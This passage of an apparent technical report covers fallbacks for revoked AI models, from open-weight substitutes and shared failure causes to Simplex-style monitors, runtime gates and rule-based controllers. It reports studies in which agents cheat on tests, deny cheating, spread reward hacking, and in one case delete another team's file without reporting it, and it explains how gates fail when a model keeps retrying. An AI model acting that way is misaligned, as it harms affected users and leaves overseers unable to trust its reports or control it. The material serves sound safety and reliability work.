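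A supplier can also retire a fallback model just when an operator needs it. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would retire on 15 June, which was three days after the government suspended Fable 5. An operator whose router still listed either model as the substitute would have had a working service over the weekend and a "not found" error on Monday.

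## Smaller models, other suppliers' models and shared faults

An operator that has lost access to everything Anthropic makes cannot fall back to an older Claude model. It can sign up with a second supplier or run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. Either option can still work after the operator loses its first supplier, but some causes of that loss would make the fallback unavailable too.

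### What a local copy buys

A supplier cannot switch off a model stored on the operator's own disks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts private hosting among the benefits of open weights, but also warns that nobody can recall a model after its release. The institute is worried about misuse if a released model turns out to be dangerous. For an operator choosing a fallback, the main attraction of open weights is that nobody can take the model back.

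A local copy does not protect against an order addressed to the operator. The February ban required federal agencies to stop using Claude, so even an agency that held the weights would have had to stop. A local copy helps when the supplier stops providing the model, whether by choice or under orders, and when the network fails.

The copy also stays the same because no supplier retires it or quietly changes it, so test results from January still apply in October. But it receives no fixes, and the operator has to decide when it has become too old to trust.

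Costs are predictable, though not always low. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), a case study of language models inside a phone game, notes that running a model on the device removes the charge per request. But an operator with its own servers pays for them all year, even if the primary model never fails.

Those servers may have to be large, because many open-weight models are. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same base (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights alone take 1.4 terabytes, and holding them requires 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The smallest model in Oliveira's game takes 614 megabytes and runs on a phone.

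Most operators would therefore rent computers for a model of Kimi's size, or pay someone to run it for them. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Either way, the operator again depends on a company that can end the service. But any host with enough chips can offer the same weights, so the operator could change hosts and keep the model.

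### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed models, which only their suppliers can run. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

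Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores higher than Fable 5, because no closed model had reached 337 before Fable 5.1. An operator who wanted a local replacement for Fable 5 could have downloaded one in November, but not in June, when it was needed. The gap also grows while a copy sits in storage, from 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity gap in October at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, before Kimi's new weights were public. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, and later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks for testing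 hacking ability. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, so the gap on that test was just under five months.

Open-weight models may lag by more than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards tests they have seen, deliberately or not. An operator's own work resembles a private test, so the operator should expect a bigger loss in performance than public rankings imply. It can measure that loss only by testing the models on its own cases.

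### What smaller models lose on agent tasks

The effect of size is hard to judge by comparing models from different years, because training methods have improved in between. OpenAI made a cleaner comparison possible in August 2025 by releasing a large and a small open-weight model on the same day. The large one has about 117 billion parameters and the small one about 21 billion, few enough to run on a good laptop. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both models' scores on agent tasks at their highest reasoning effort.

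On SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software, the large model solved 62.4% of problems and the small one 60.7%. On the retail part of Tau-Bench, in which an agent handles simulated customers' orders under a shop's rules, the large model scored 67.8% and the small one 54.8%. The small model therefore failed about 40% more often than the large one on the shop's orders, but only about 5% more often on repairs. One possible reason is that an agent repairing software can run the code and see that it is still broken, while a shop's agent that misreads a refund rule gets no such warning.

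The small model also did worse when it reasoned less. At low reasoning effort, its score on software repairs fell to 37.4%, compared with 47.9% for the large model. A small fallback that has to answer quickly may therefore lose much more performance than one that can take several minutes. These models are more than a year old, so the size of the gap has probably changed.

Much smaller models can fail at tasks that larger ones almost always get right. Oliveira wanted a model to write complete puzzles for a word-guessing game, each with a word, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. The two models that shipped, with 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, ran on players' phones. Small models produced words with the wrong number of letters, translated labels that the software expected in English, and got worse after about three puzzles in one session. After five days and four rewrites of the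 prompts, Oliveira took the words from a prepared list and had the model write only three short hints. If the model failed, ordinary code supplied the hints.

This is one developer's experience with one game, but the fix was to simplify the task until the model could do it, and an operator can do the same with a fallback. For example, a small model that cannot resolve customer complaints may still be able to sort them by subject for staff.

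### Cheating in Gray Swan's tests

A fallback may finish its tasks by cheating. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

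Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A system that fell back from Neon to Flash would have cheated almost eight times as often. But Flash is from an older generation as well as a cheaper tier, so the difference could be due to its size, its age or both. Comparisons within the same generation are better evidence of the effect of size.

| Models | Share of runs with cheating | Main differences |
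|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | Tier |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | Tier |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0% and 62.8% | Tier and generation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | Developer |

The tiers are a rough guide to size, and Hydrogen's is based mainly on its name. OpenAI's two models score almost the same. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a change of 7.5 percentage points in a single scenario would account for the whole difference. The gap between Google's models would require large differences in at least three scenarios. A cheaper model from the same generation can therefore be about as honest as the flagship or much less honest, and the operator has to check the scores for the particular pair.

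InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, although two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were worse. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. In October, Artificial Analysis had scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index of general ability, as Willison noted. An operator who chose a fallback on that index alone would not have anticipated the difference in cheating.

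### Safeguards that stay with the supplier

Some of a model's protections are in its weights and stay with the model wherever it runs, while the rest run on the supplier's computers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the two separately, with one part on how Google trained the model and others on checks while it answers, monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and special access for trusted users.

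| Safeguard | Where it is | What happens with a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and deliberately weakened skills | The weights | They remain until someone retrains the model |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | The supplier's service | The operator has to install its own |
| Monitoring for attacks | The supplier's service | The operator sees only its own traffic |
| Suspending accounts and vetting users | The supplier's service | The operator has to control access itself |

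Maier reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing its weights. Because this safeguard is in the weights, it doesn't need a classifier, but it also makes the model less useful to people who defend networks, and anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

Monitoring is harder to replace than a classifier because a supplier can notice the same trick across many accounts, while an operator running a local copy might see it only once and mistake it for an odd request. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company expected some attacks to get past Fable 5's safeguards and relied on monitoring to find and stop them, keeping customers' data for 30 days to do so.

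Losing the supplier's safeguards matters most for services open to the public. Few hospital staff who use a model to summarise records are likely to be trying to build a weapon, and the hospital may be glad that no outside company keeps the records for a month. If anyone can use the service, the operator needs its own screening and a way to block users before it switches to the local copy. Switching to another closed supplier avoids some of this work because the new supplier has its own safeguards, but they will block different requests.

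### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both the primary model and its fallback. In the simplest case, both models are on one supplier's account, so closing the account removes both.

Suppose that the primary has a 5% chance of revocation in a given year, and that 30% of the possible causes would also disable the fallback. The chance of losing both to one cause is

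$$0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$$

or 1.5% a year. If the two models were independent, and each had a 5% chance of revocation, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The shared causes make a double loss six times as likely. These percentages are invented, since nobody has enough revocations to count, but the comparison holds for any similar figures.

This even understates the problem, because two independent revocations in one year will usually happen months apart, so the operator can use one model while the other is unavailable. If each lasted 18 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 did, they would overlap only about one time in ten, and the chance of having neither model would be about 0.02% a year. A common cause removes both at once, so on these figures the operator is about sixty times as likely to be left with neither model as it would be if revocations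 were independent.

Reducing the shared causes therefore helps more than finding a fallback that is slightly more reliable by itself. If only 10% of causes were shared, the risk from them would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%.

Engineers in other fields also worry about shared faults. Operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that software faults are the main common-cause concern, because every identical copy contains them, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*. A second copy of a program protects against a broken computer but not against mistakes in the code, so the established defence is a second program with a different design.

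### Whether independent designs fail independently

Knight and Leveson tested that defence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

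Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. The programmers had not copied each other, but some cases in the problem were harder, and different people went wrong on them.

Supporters of writing several versions objected to how the researchers ran the experiment, and student programs from the 1980s are a distant comparison for language models. Diversity also still has real value, since on more than 99.8% of the inputs at most one of the 27 programs failed. Knight and Leveson refuted only the assumption that failure rates can be multiplied together, as in the 0.25% above, just because different people did the work.

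Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

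Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A more capable substitute will do more of the primary model's work, but it will probably also share more of its mistakes.

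Similarity in multiple-choice answers need not carry over to behaviour, but there is some evidence that it does. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. If an operator had withdrawn any one of them for cheating, the other four would have had the same fault. But Gray Swan's results range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so changing models can still make a shared fault much rarer or much more frequent.

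A fallback can also pick up a fault from the work it inherits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among those who saw a cheat that had passed the checks, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70% against 32%).

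A fallback that takes over a half-finished job differs slightly from the teammates Vaid studied, but it reads the same kind of record. If the operator revoked the primary for cheating, giving its log to another company's model could bring the cheating back. Removing the cheats from the log first would be a sensible precaution.

Shared faults don't matter much when a model is revoked for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was about contracts, so Cursor's users were better off with a replacement that behaved as much like the old model as possible. Operators therefore have reason to prepare both a similar model for losses of this kind and a dissimilar one in case the primary model is revoked over a defect.

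### Shared hosts, training data and jurisdiction

Two suppliers may depend on the same company without their customers knowing. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, though nothing was wrong with either model. Cloudflare's report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the fault to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise bots, and the software crashed when it read the file. The joint failure of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 may have been similar.

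Cloud computing creates the same dependence. If an operator uses Claude through Amazon's cloud and falls back to Ergo on machines rented from Amazon, a single dispute over its Amazon account could cut off both models. To avoid this, the fallback needs a different host, a different network route, and login details that do not pass through the first host.

Models can also share faults through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can learn the old one's mistakes along with its skills. American companies have accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and three US security agencies have taken up the matter. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot denies the accusation and credits the gains in Kimi K3 to new designs for the model and its training. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1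 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

That is fair evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying. It is weaker evidence about what K3.1 Pro inherited, because the model has the same base as K3, and the new defences could not remove anything K3 had already learned. An operator who wants a Chinese model because it should fail differently from Claude would do better to test both on the same difficult cases than to rely on either side's account.

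A government can also disrupt more than one supplier's models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to the US Commerce Department's authority, and Greenberg Traurig described the June directive as an escalation with broad implications for developing and deploying AI tools. The request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 followed within weeks. A customer who had moved from one American supplier's newest model to another's could have faced government restrictions twice in a month.

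An order to an American supplier does not bind Moonshot, so it would not have covered Kimi. But an American operator would still be subject to American law, and the accusations of distillation could become a reason to forbid the model. For a company in Europe, a local copy of a European or Chinese model removes more of the risk of action by the US government, but does not change the risk of action by the EU.

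### Whether switching removed the risk in June

Switching models makes no one safer if the concern that led to the revocation applies equally to the substitute. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, which implies that this happened in June. If Anthropic is right, a customer who moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 still had the capability that had alarmed the government, and no longer needed a bypass to use it.

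The opposing view is that the risk from a bypass depends on how capable the model is without its safeguards. Without them, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, then the most capable hacking model Anthropic had released. A bypass that turns up a few minor flaws could be the first sign of a wider one, which would give an attacker far more on Fable 5 than on a weaker model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way around any model's safeguards. A government could therefore accept that GPT-5.5 could reproduce the demonstration in Amazon's report and still consider GPT-5.5 safer than Fable 5.

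Anthropic and the officials were addressing different risks. Anthropic had good evidence about the harm described in the report, and switching models did little to reduce it. The officials were worried about harm that nobody had yet demonstrated. A less capable substitute does help against that kind of harm, but outsiders could not judge how likely it was without technical details.

Their reasoning also holds only for a limited time. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro is now about as good at hacking as Mythos 5 was in June, and its weights have been public since 4 November. An official who applied the June standard today would also have to object to Kimi as a fallback, but no order to Moonshot could withdraw the copies operators already hold.

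## Rule-based controllers

A rule-based controller follows fixed instructions and contains no AI model, so it keeps working when an operator loses access to all its models. It is also unlikely to share the primary model's mistakes, because its design is so different. However, it can do less than the primary model. Engineers have developed ways to pair a capable controller that they cannot fully trust with a simple one that they do trust, for use in vehicles, aircraft and other machines.

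### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance primary controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers in this field call the fallback the recovery function. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) reports that Seto and colleagues proposed the name Simplex in 1998, and that Lui Sha applied the design to aerospace in 2001, describing it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

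Many times a second, the monitor reads the sensors and checks whether the simple controller could still bring the system to safety. If so, it lets the primary's command through. If the system is getting too close to the point where the simple controller could no longer do this, the monitor disconnects the primary and the simple controller takes over. Airliners and chemical plants use related arrangements, in which simpler controls back up more capable ones.

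Runtime assurance is the general name for designs that check and override an unproven controller while it is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unproven controller was a person. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system monitored the aircraft and needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, so this kind of monitor can also handle a model that has stopped producing output.

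*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. It also recommends that such models assist with perception and planning without controlling the machine directly. Limiting the model's role in this way would also leave less for a fallback to replace. The paper is a research agenda and reports no measurements.

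### The recoverable region

The simple controller can rescue the system from only some states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the recoverable region, the smaller set of states from which a given fallback controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The size of this region depends on the controller.

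A small example shows how to calculate it. Let $x$ be how far a system has drifted from balance, and let $u$ be the controller's push, which can be at most 2 in either direction. The drift changes at the rate

$$x' = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 2$$

Like a leaning pole, the system falls faster the further it is from balance. At $x = 1.5$, a full push back gives a rate of $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, so the system returns towards balance. At $x = 2$, a full push only holds it still, and at $x = 2.5$ it keeps falling whatever the controller does. The simple controller can therefore restore balance only while $|x|$ is below 2.

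Switching also takes time. Suppose that the primary pushes the wrong way, with $u = 2$, until the fallback takes over after $d$ seconds. Starting from $x_0$, the system reaches

$$x(d) = (x_0 + 2)e^{d} - 2$$

This has to be below 2, so $x_0$ must be below $4e^{-d} - 2$. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to switch before $|x|$ reaches about 1.62. If the primary stops sending commands and no input acts on the system, the limit is $2e^{-d}$, or about 1.81.

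| Delay before the fallback takes over | Limit if the primary pushes the wrong way | Limit if nothing pushes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 s | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 s | 0.43 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 s | No safe state | 0.99 |

With a delay of 0.7 seconds, the fallback could not guarantee a recovery even from perfect balance if the primary pushed the wrong way. The solar telescope's fallback chain can take up to a minute to switch, which is acceptable for a telescope but far too slow here. Designers also have to decide what the machine does after the primary's last command, as the last column shows. If a motor repeats that command until a new one arrives, and the command was a full push outwards, the stricter limits apply even though the primary has only stopped sending commands.

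### Staying recoverable when revocation can come at any moment

A skilled primary could hold this system at $x = 1.9$ indefinitely by pushing back with exactly the right force. But if the operator lost the primary and the fallback took 0.1 seconds to start, the system would drift to 2.1, and the fallback could not bring it back. Since revocation can come at any moment, the primary must always keep the system where the fallback can recover it, however well the primary is performing. A monitor that reacts only to bad behaviour does not ensure this, because nothing would look wrong while the primary held the system at 1.9.

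The same reasoning applies to software agents. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, and the fallback is a script that restores the old one. The script stops working once the agent deletes the old records. To keep the migration recoverable, the agent must not delete the old records until ordinary software has checked the new copy.

The fallback may also have to stay in control for a long time. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of safe states for machines that cannot park, such as an aircraft flying in circles or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it would reach such a state. An aircraft can circle safely only until its fuel runs low, so the fallback needs a plan for landing if the revocation might last 18 days.

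The system also needs a rule for returning to the primary. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if it stays on its backup until it meets a set release condition, and unlatched if it returns to the primary as soon as the state is safe again. An unlatched system suits a primary that makes occasional mistakes, but revocation requires a latched one, for the same reason that the solar telescope's chain would need a trigger that stays set.

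### ASTM F3269

In 2017, ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned these ideas into F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a draft of its second edition, which divides the system into five kinds of component.

| Component | What it does | Does it need proof that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main job, for example as a learning autopilot | No |
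| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other safety components use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Watches for misbehaviour and chooses a recovery function | Yes |
| Switch | Connects the chosen function | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

A component's assurance level is how much evidence of correctness it must have, given the harm its failure could cause. Designers work out what level the complex function's job would require, and the safety components must meet that level. If a mistake in the job could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need the highest level. A smaller language model would therefore be a poor recovery function for dangerous work, because such evidence is hard to produce for any language model.

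The draft also requires designers to list the conditions in which they want the complex function to operate, such as its range of speeds. In each condition, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the complex function from operating in that condition.

This rule comes close to what revocation requires, although the draft is concerned with functions that misbehave. An operator that followed it would never use its primary model in a situation with no safe way out. But the rule covers safety and does not guarantee continued service. One of the draft's examples is a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center whose recovery function ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never flies over a town. In another, a recovery function backs up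 a learning autopilot, and the human pilot backs up both.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two working Simplex systems with neural networks as the primary controllers (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). They put the monitor and the simple controller in an isolated part of the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side would not reach them.

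Their first machine was a pendulum that a motorised arm balances upright. They described the recoverable region with an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the region's edge. When the index reached 1, the monitor switched to the simple controller. To avoid rapid switching, it returned control to the network only when the index had fallen to 0.1. The monitor also checked every two milliseconds that the network was still sending new commands. In the run they show, someone pushed the pendulum hard and the network drove it towards a fall. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

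In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. A model that answers over the internet could not control such a machine directly.

Nesti and colleagues also lacked the computing time to have the monitor predict the next state and switch before the system leaves the region, as it should in theory. They relied instead on having drawn the region cautiously. They tested this boundary by sampling it in simulation while varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and found no state from which the simple controller failed, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers know the region. If they draw it too small, the system falls back too often, and if they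 draw it too large, the fallback can fail.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor of about 20 metres. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stopped it until a human operator allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover wove from side to side, but the monitor slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

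These demonstrations are individual runs, and the researchers give no failure rate. They set the rover's side limits less cautiously than the front ones because the corridor was narrow. If the operator permanently lost the network, the pendulum's simple controller could keep it balanced for as long as necessary, since balancing a pendulum does not require AI. The rover would be stuck, because its simple controller can only slow it down or stop it and has no way of finding the end of the corridor.

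### Fallback plans when no controller is proven

For some machines, nobody can prove that any useful controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Simplex that doesn't need such a proof, because neither the primary nor the backup controller has to be correct.

At each step, the primary model proposes its next command. The backup controller then generates a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, for example with a car parked at the roadside. A trusted checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or arrives too late, the checker continues with the last plan that passed. If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the checker replaces a stored plan only with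 another safe plan. In a simulation with 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks on their own caused a collision, while the same networks with the checker kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

This design is well suited to revocation because the plan is already stored when the models are revoked. An operator could even use the same supplier's model for both controllers and lose both at once without danger. However, the checker needs an accurate model of the machine and enough time to run it. The stored plan only brings the machine to safety, so another fallback has to continue the work.

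### Replacing the model without redoing the safety case

An operator may want to put a substitute model behind an existing monitor. Redoing the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use) for each new model could take longer than the revocation lasts. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves when the operator does not need to redo it.

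In their design, a gate stands between the model and the machine. It works out a set of permitted actions from trusted data. If the model proposes an action in that set, the machine carries it out. Otherwise a proven fallback takes over. When the model has no way around the gate, the chance of breaking a safety rule is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the gate ever misjudges the state of the machine, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that it miscalculates at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the risk remaining in the original design, including the fallback. If the gate calculates without random sampling, $\varepsilon_t$ can be zero. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so an operator can replace the model, even in the middle of a task, without changing the limit. With a worse model, the gate will reject more proposals, so the fallback will run more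 often and the machine will get less done.

The guarantee fails if the gate tests each proposal separately and the model can keep trying. Suppose that the gate wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time. If a model proposes ten unsafe actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If a rule-based gate has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one in 50 attempts is 92%. A weaker substitute model will probably have more proposals rejected and so make more attempts. The same gate could therefore be adequate for the primary model but much less safe with the substitute. Skipping the check whenever the model reports high confidence would also break the gate's safety guarantee, since a bad model can report high confidence every time.

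Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every gate. If two situations produce identical sensor readings but an action is safe in only one of them, a gate that approves the action 90% of the time when it is safe must also approve it at least 90% of the time when it is dangerous. Better software cannot fix this, so designers have to either improve the sensors or forbid the action in both situations.

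These mathematical results apply to a system with a single gate and cover only the safety rules that engineers have written down. A gate that prevents a robot from hitting people would not detect a substitute model packing the wrong parts.

### What traffic lights lose without the language model

*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in a simulation of traffic lights at a four-way junction. A language model reads plain-English instructions about emergency vehicles and lists the routes that need priority. A separate neural network, trained to manage traffic, then sets the lights. If the language model fails, the list stays empty and the network keeps controlling the lights.

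The fallback is therefore a simpler learned controller, not a set of rules. The tests also included two rule-based controllers. A fixed-time controller repeats the same sequence regardless of traffic, and an actuated controller extends a green light while sensors detect cars.

| What controls the lights | Average emergency wait | Average wait for all vehicles | Vehicles through per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
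| Neural network with language model | 23.5 s | 77.5 s | 9.26 |
| Neural network alone | 72.4 s | 74.9 s | 10.31 |
| Actuated rules | 87.4 s | 99.6 s | 6.31 |
| Fixed-time rules | 91.2 s | 108.2 s | 4.23 |

Losing the language model tripled the wait for emergency vehicles. Other vehicles waited slightly less because the lights no longer held them up to let emergency vehicles through. An operator who watched only the average wait would have thought the failure had improved service. Falling back further, to fixed-time rules, made emergency vehicles wait almost four times as long as with the full system and cut the number of vehicles getting through by more than half.

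Payra and colleagues also made the language model fail with set probabilities. The average emergency wait was 28.4 seconds when it failed in 10% of the simulated runs and 47.9 seconds when it failed in half of them. These figures match weighted averages of the 23.5-second wait with the model and the 72.4-second wait without it, because each run took place entirely with or entirely without the model. The test therefore shows how much longer the wait is without the model, but not what happens if the model fails while an ambulance is approaching.

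Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The researchers report that 84.7% of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute with the neural network alone, but that the average was 72.4 seconds. The direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size.

Much of the loss looks avoidable. The language model only turns a sentence into a list of routes, and Payra and colleagues note that simple rules could do the same. A dispatcher could choose "from" and "to" in two menus. The menus would be less convenient than typing a sentence, but they would give the network the same information, and no supplier could withdraw them.

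### Work that has no rule-based equivalent

Menus can replace the language model at a junction because there are only 16 possible routes. But nobody can list in advance every request to draft a letter or write a program, or write fixed instructions for answering them. Simplex also needs a measurable state and a known boundary between safe and unsafe states. A pendulum's angle is easy to measure, but there is no similar measure of whether a legal letter makes the right argument.

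Rules can still limit what a model does in open-ended work. A simple program can stop an agent from paying a refund above £50 or deleting a file outside its own folder, even though the program could not answer the customer or write the code itself. These limits are worth keeping when a substitute model takes over. Without a substitute, a rule-based fallback can only send template replies, offer fixed menus or refuse requests.

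A template is text that people write in advance, with gaps for details such as a name or a date. It works for requests that are frequent and similar, such as confirming an appointment. Templates are predictable, and staff can check every sentence beforehand. The main danger is sending a template that does not fit the request, such as a delivery confirmation to a customer who wrote that the delivery arrived broken.

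A fixed menu reduces that danger by asking the user to choose. A bank's assistant could offer to show a balance, block a card or pass on a message. The menu needs to include urgent tasks as well as common ones. Few customers may need to block a card on a given day, but they cannot wait for the model to return.

For everything else, the service should refuse clearly and save the request for someone to handle later. A coding assistant might still offer spelling checks, formatting and automated tests, which don't need a language model, while telling the user that it cannot write new code. This is far less useful than the primary model, but safer than producing template-based code that may only appear to work.

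An operator can estimate how much service a rule-based fallback would preserve by sorting a few hundred recent requests into those a template could answer, those a menu could handle and those that need a model or a person. If templates and menus covered 70% of requests, staff would have to handle the other 30%, which may also be the most difficult. If they covered only 5%, as is likely for a drafting service, the fallback could do little more than tell users that the service is unavailable.

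### When the old rules engine is gone

A rule-based system has to be kept in working order if it is to serve as a fallback. Many organisations had one before they adopted AI and may see it as the natural choice, as the solar telescope's engineers did.

An operator that has dismantled its old rule-based system cannot rebuild it quickly enough when the model is revoked, especially if the people who understood the rules have left. Even an operator that kept a copy of the software may have cancelled the licence or removed the machines and connections the software needs. Without a working rule-based system, the operator can only have a person take over or stop the operation, even if the continuity plan lists the old system as the fallback.

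An unmaintained system can be worse than a missing one, because people still count on it. Prices, laws and product names change, but the rules still contain the old ones. Another team may change a database so that the rule engine can no longer read it. Engineers call this a latent failure, a fault in a standby component that stays hidden until someone tests or needs the component. A crash is obvious, but an engine that approves claims under last year's policy may run for days before anybody notices. Somebody has to be responsible for updating the rules whenever the business changes.

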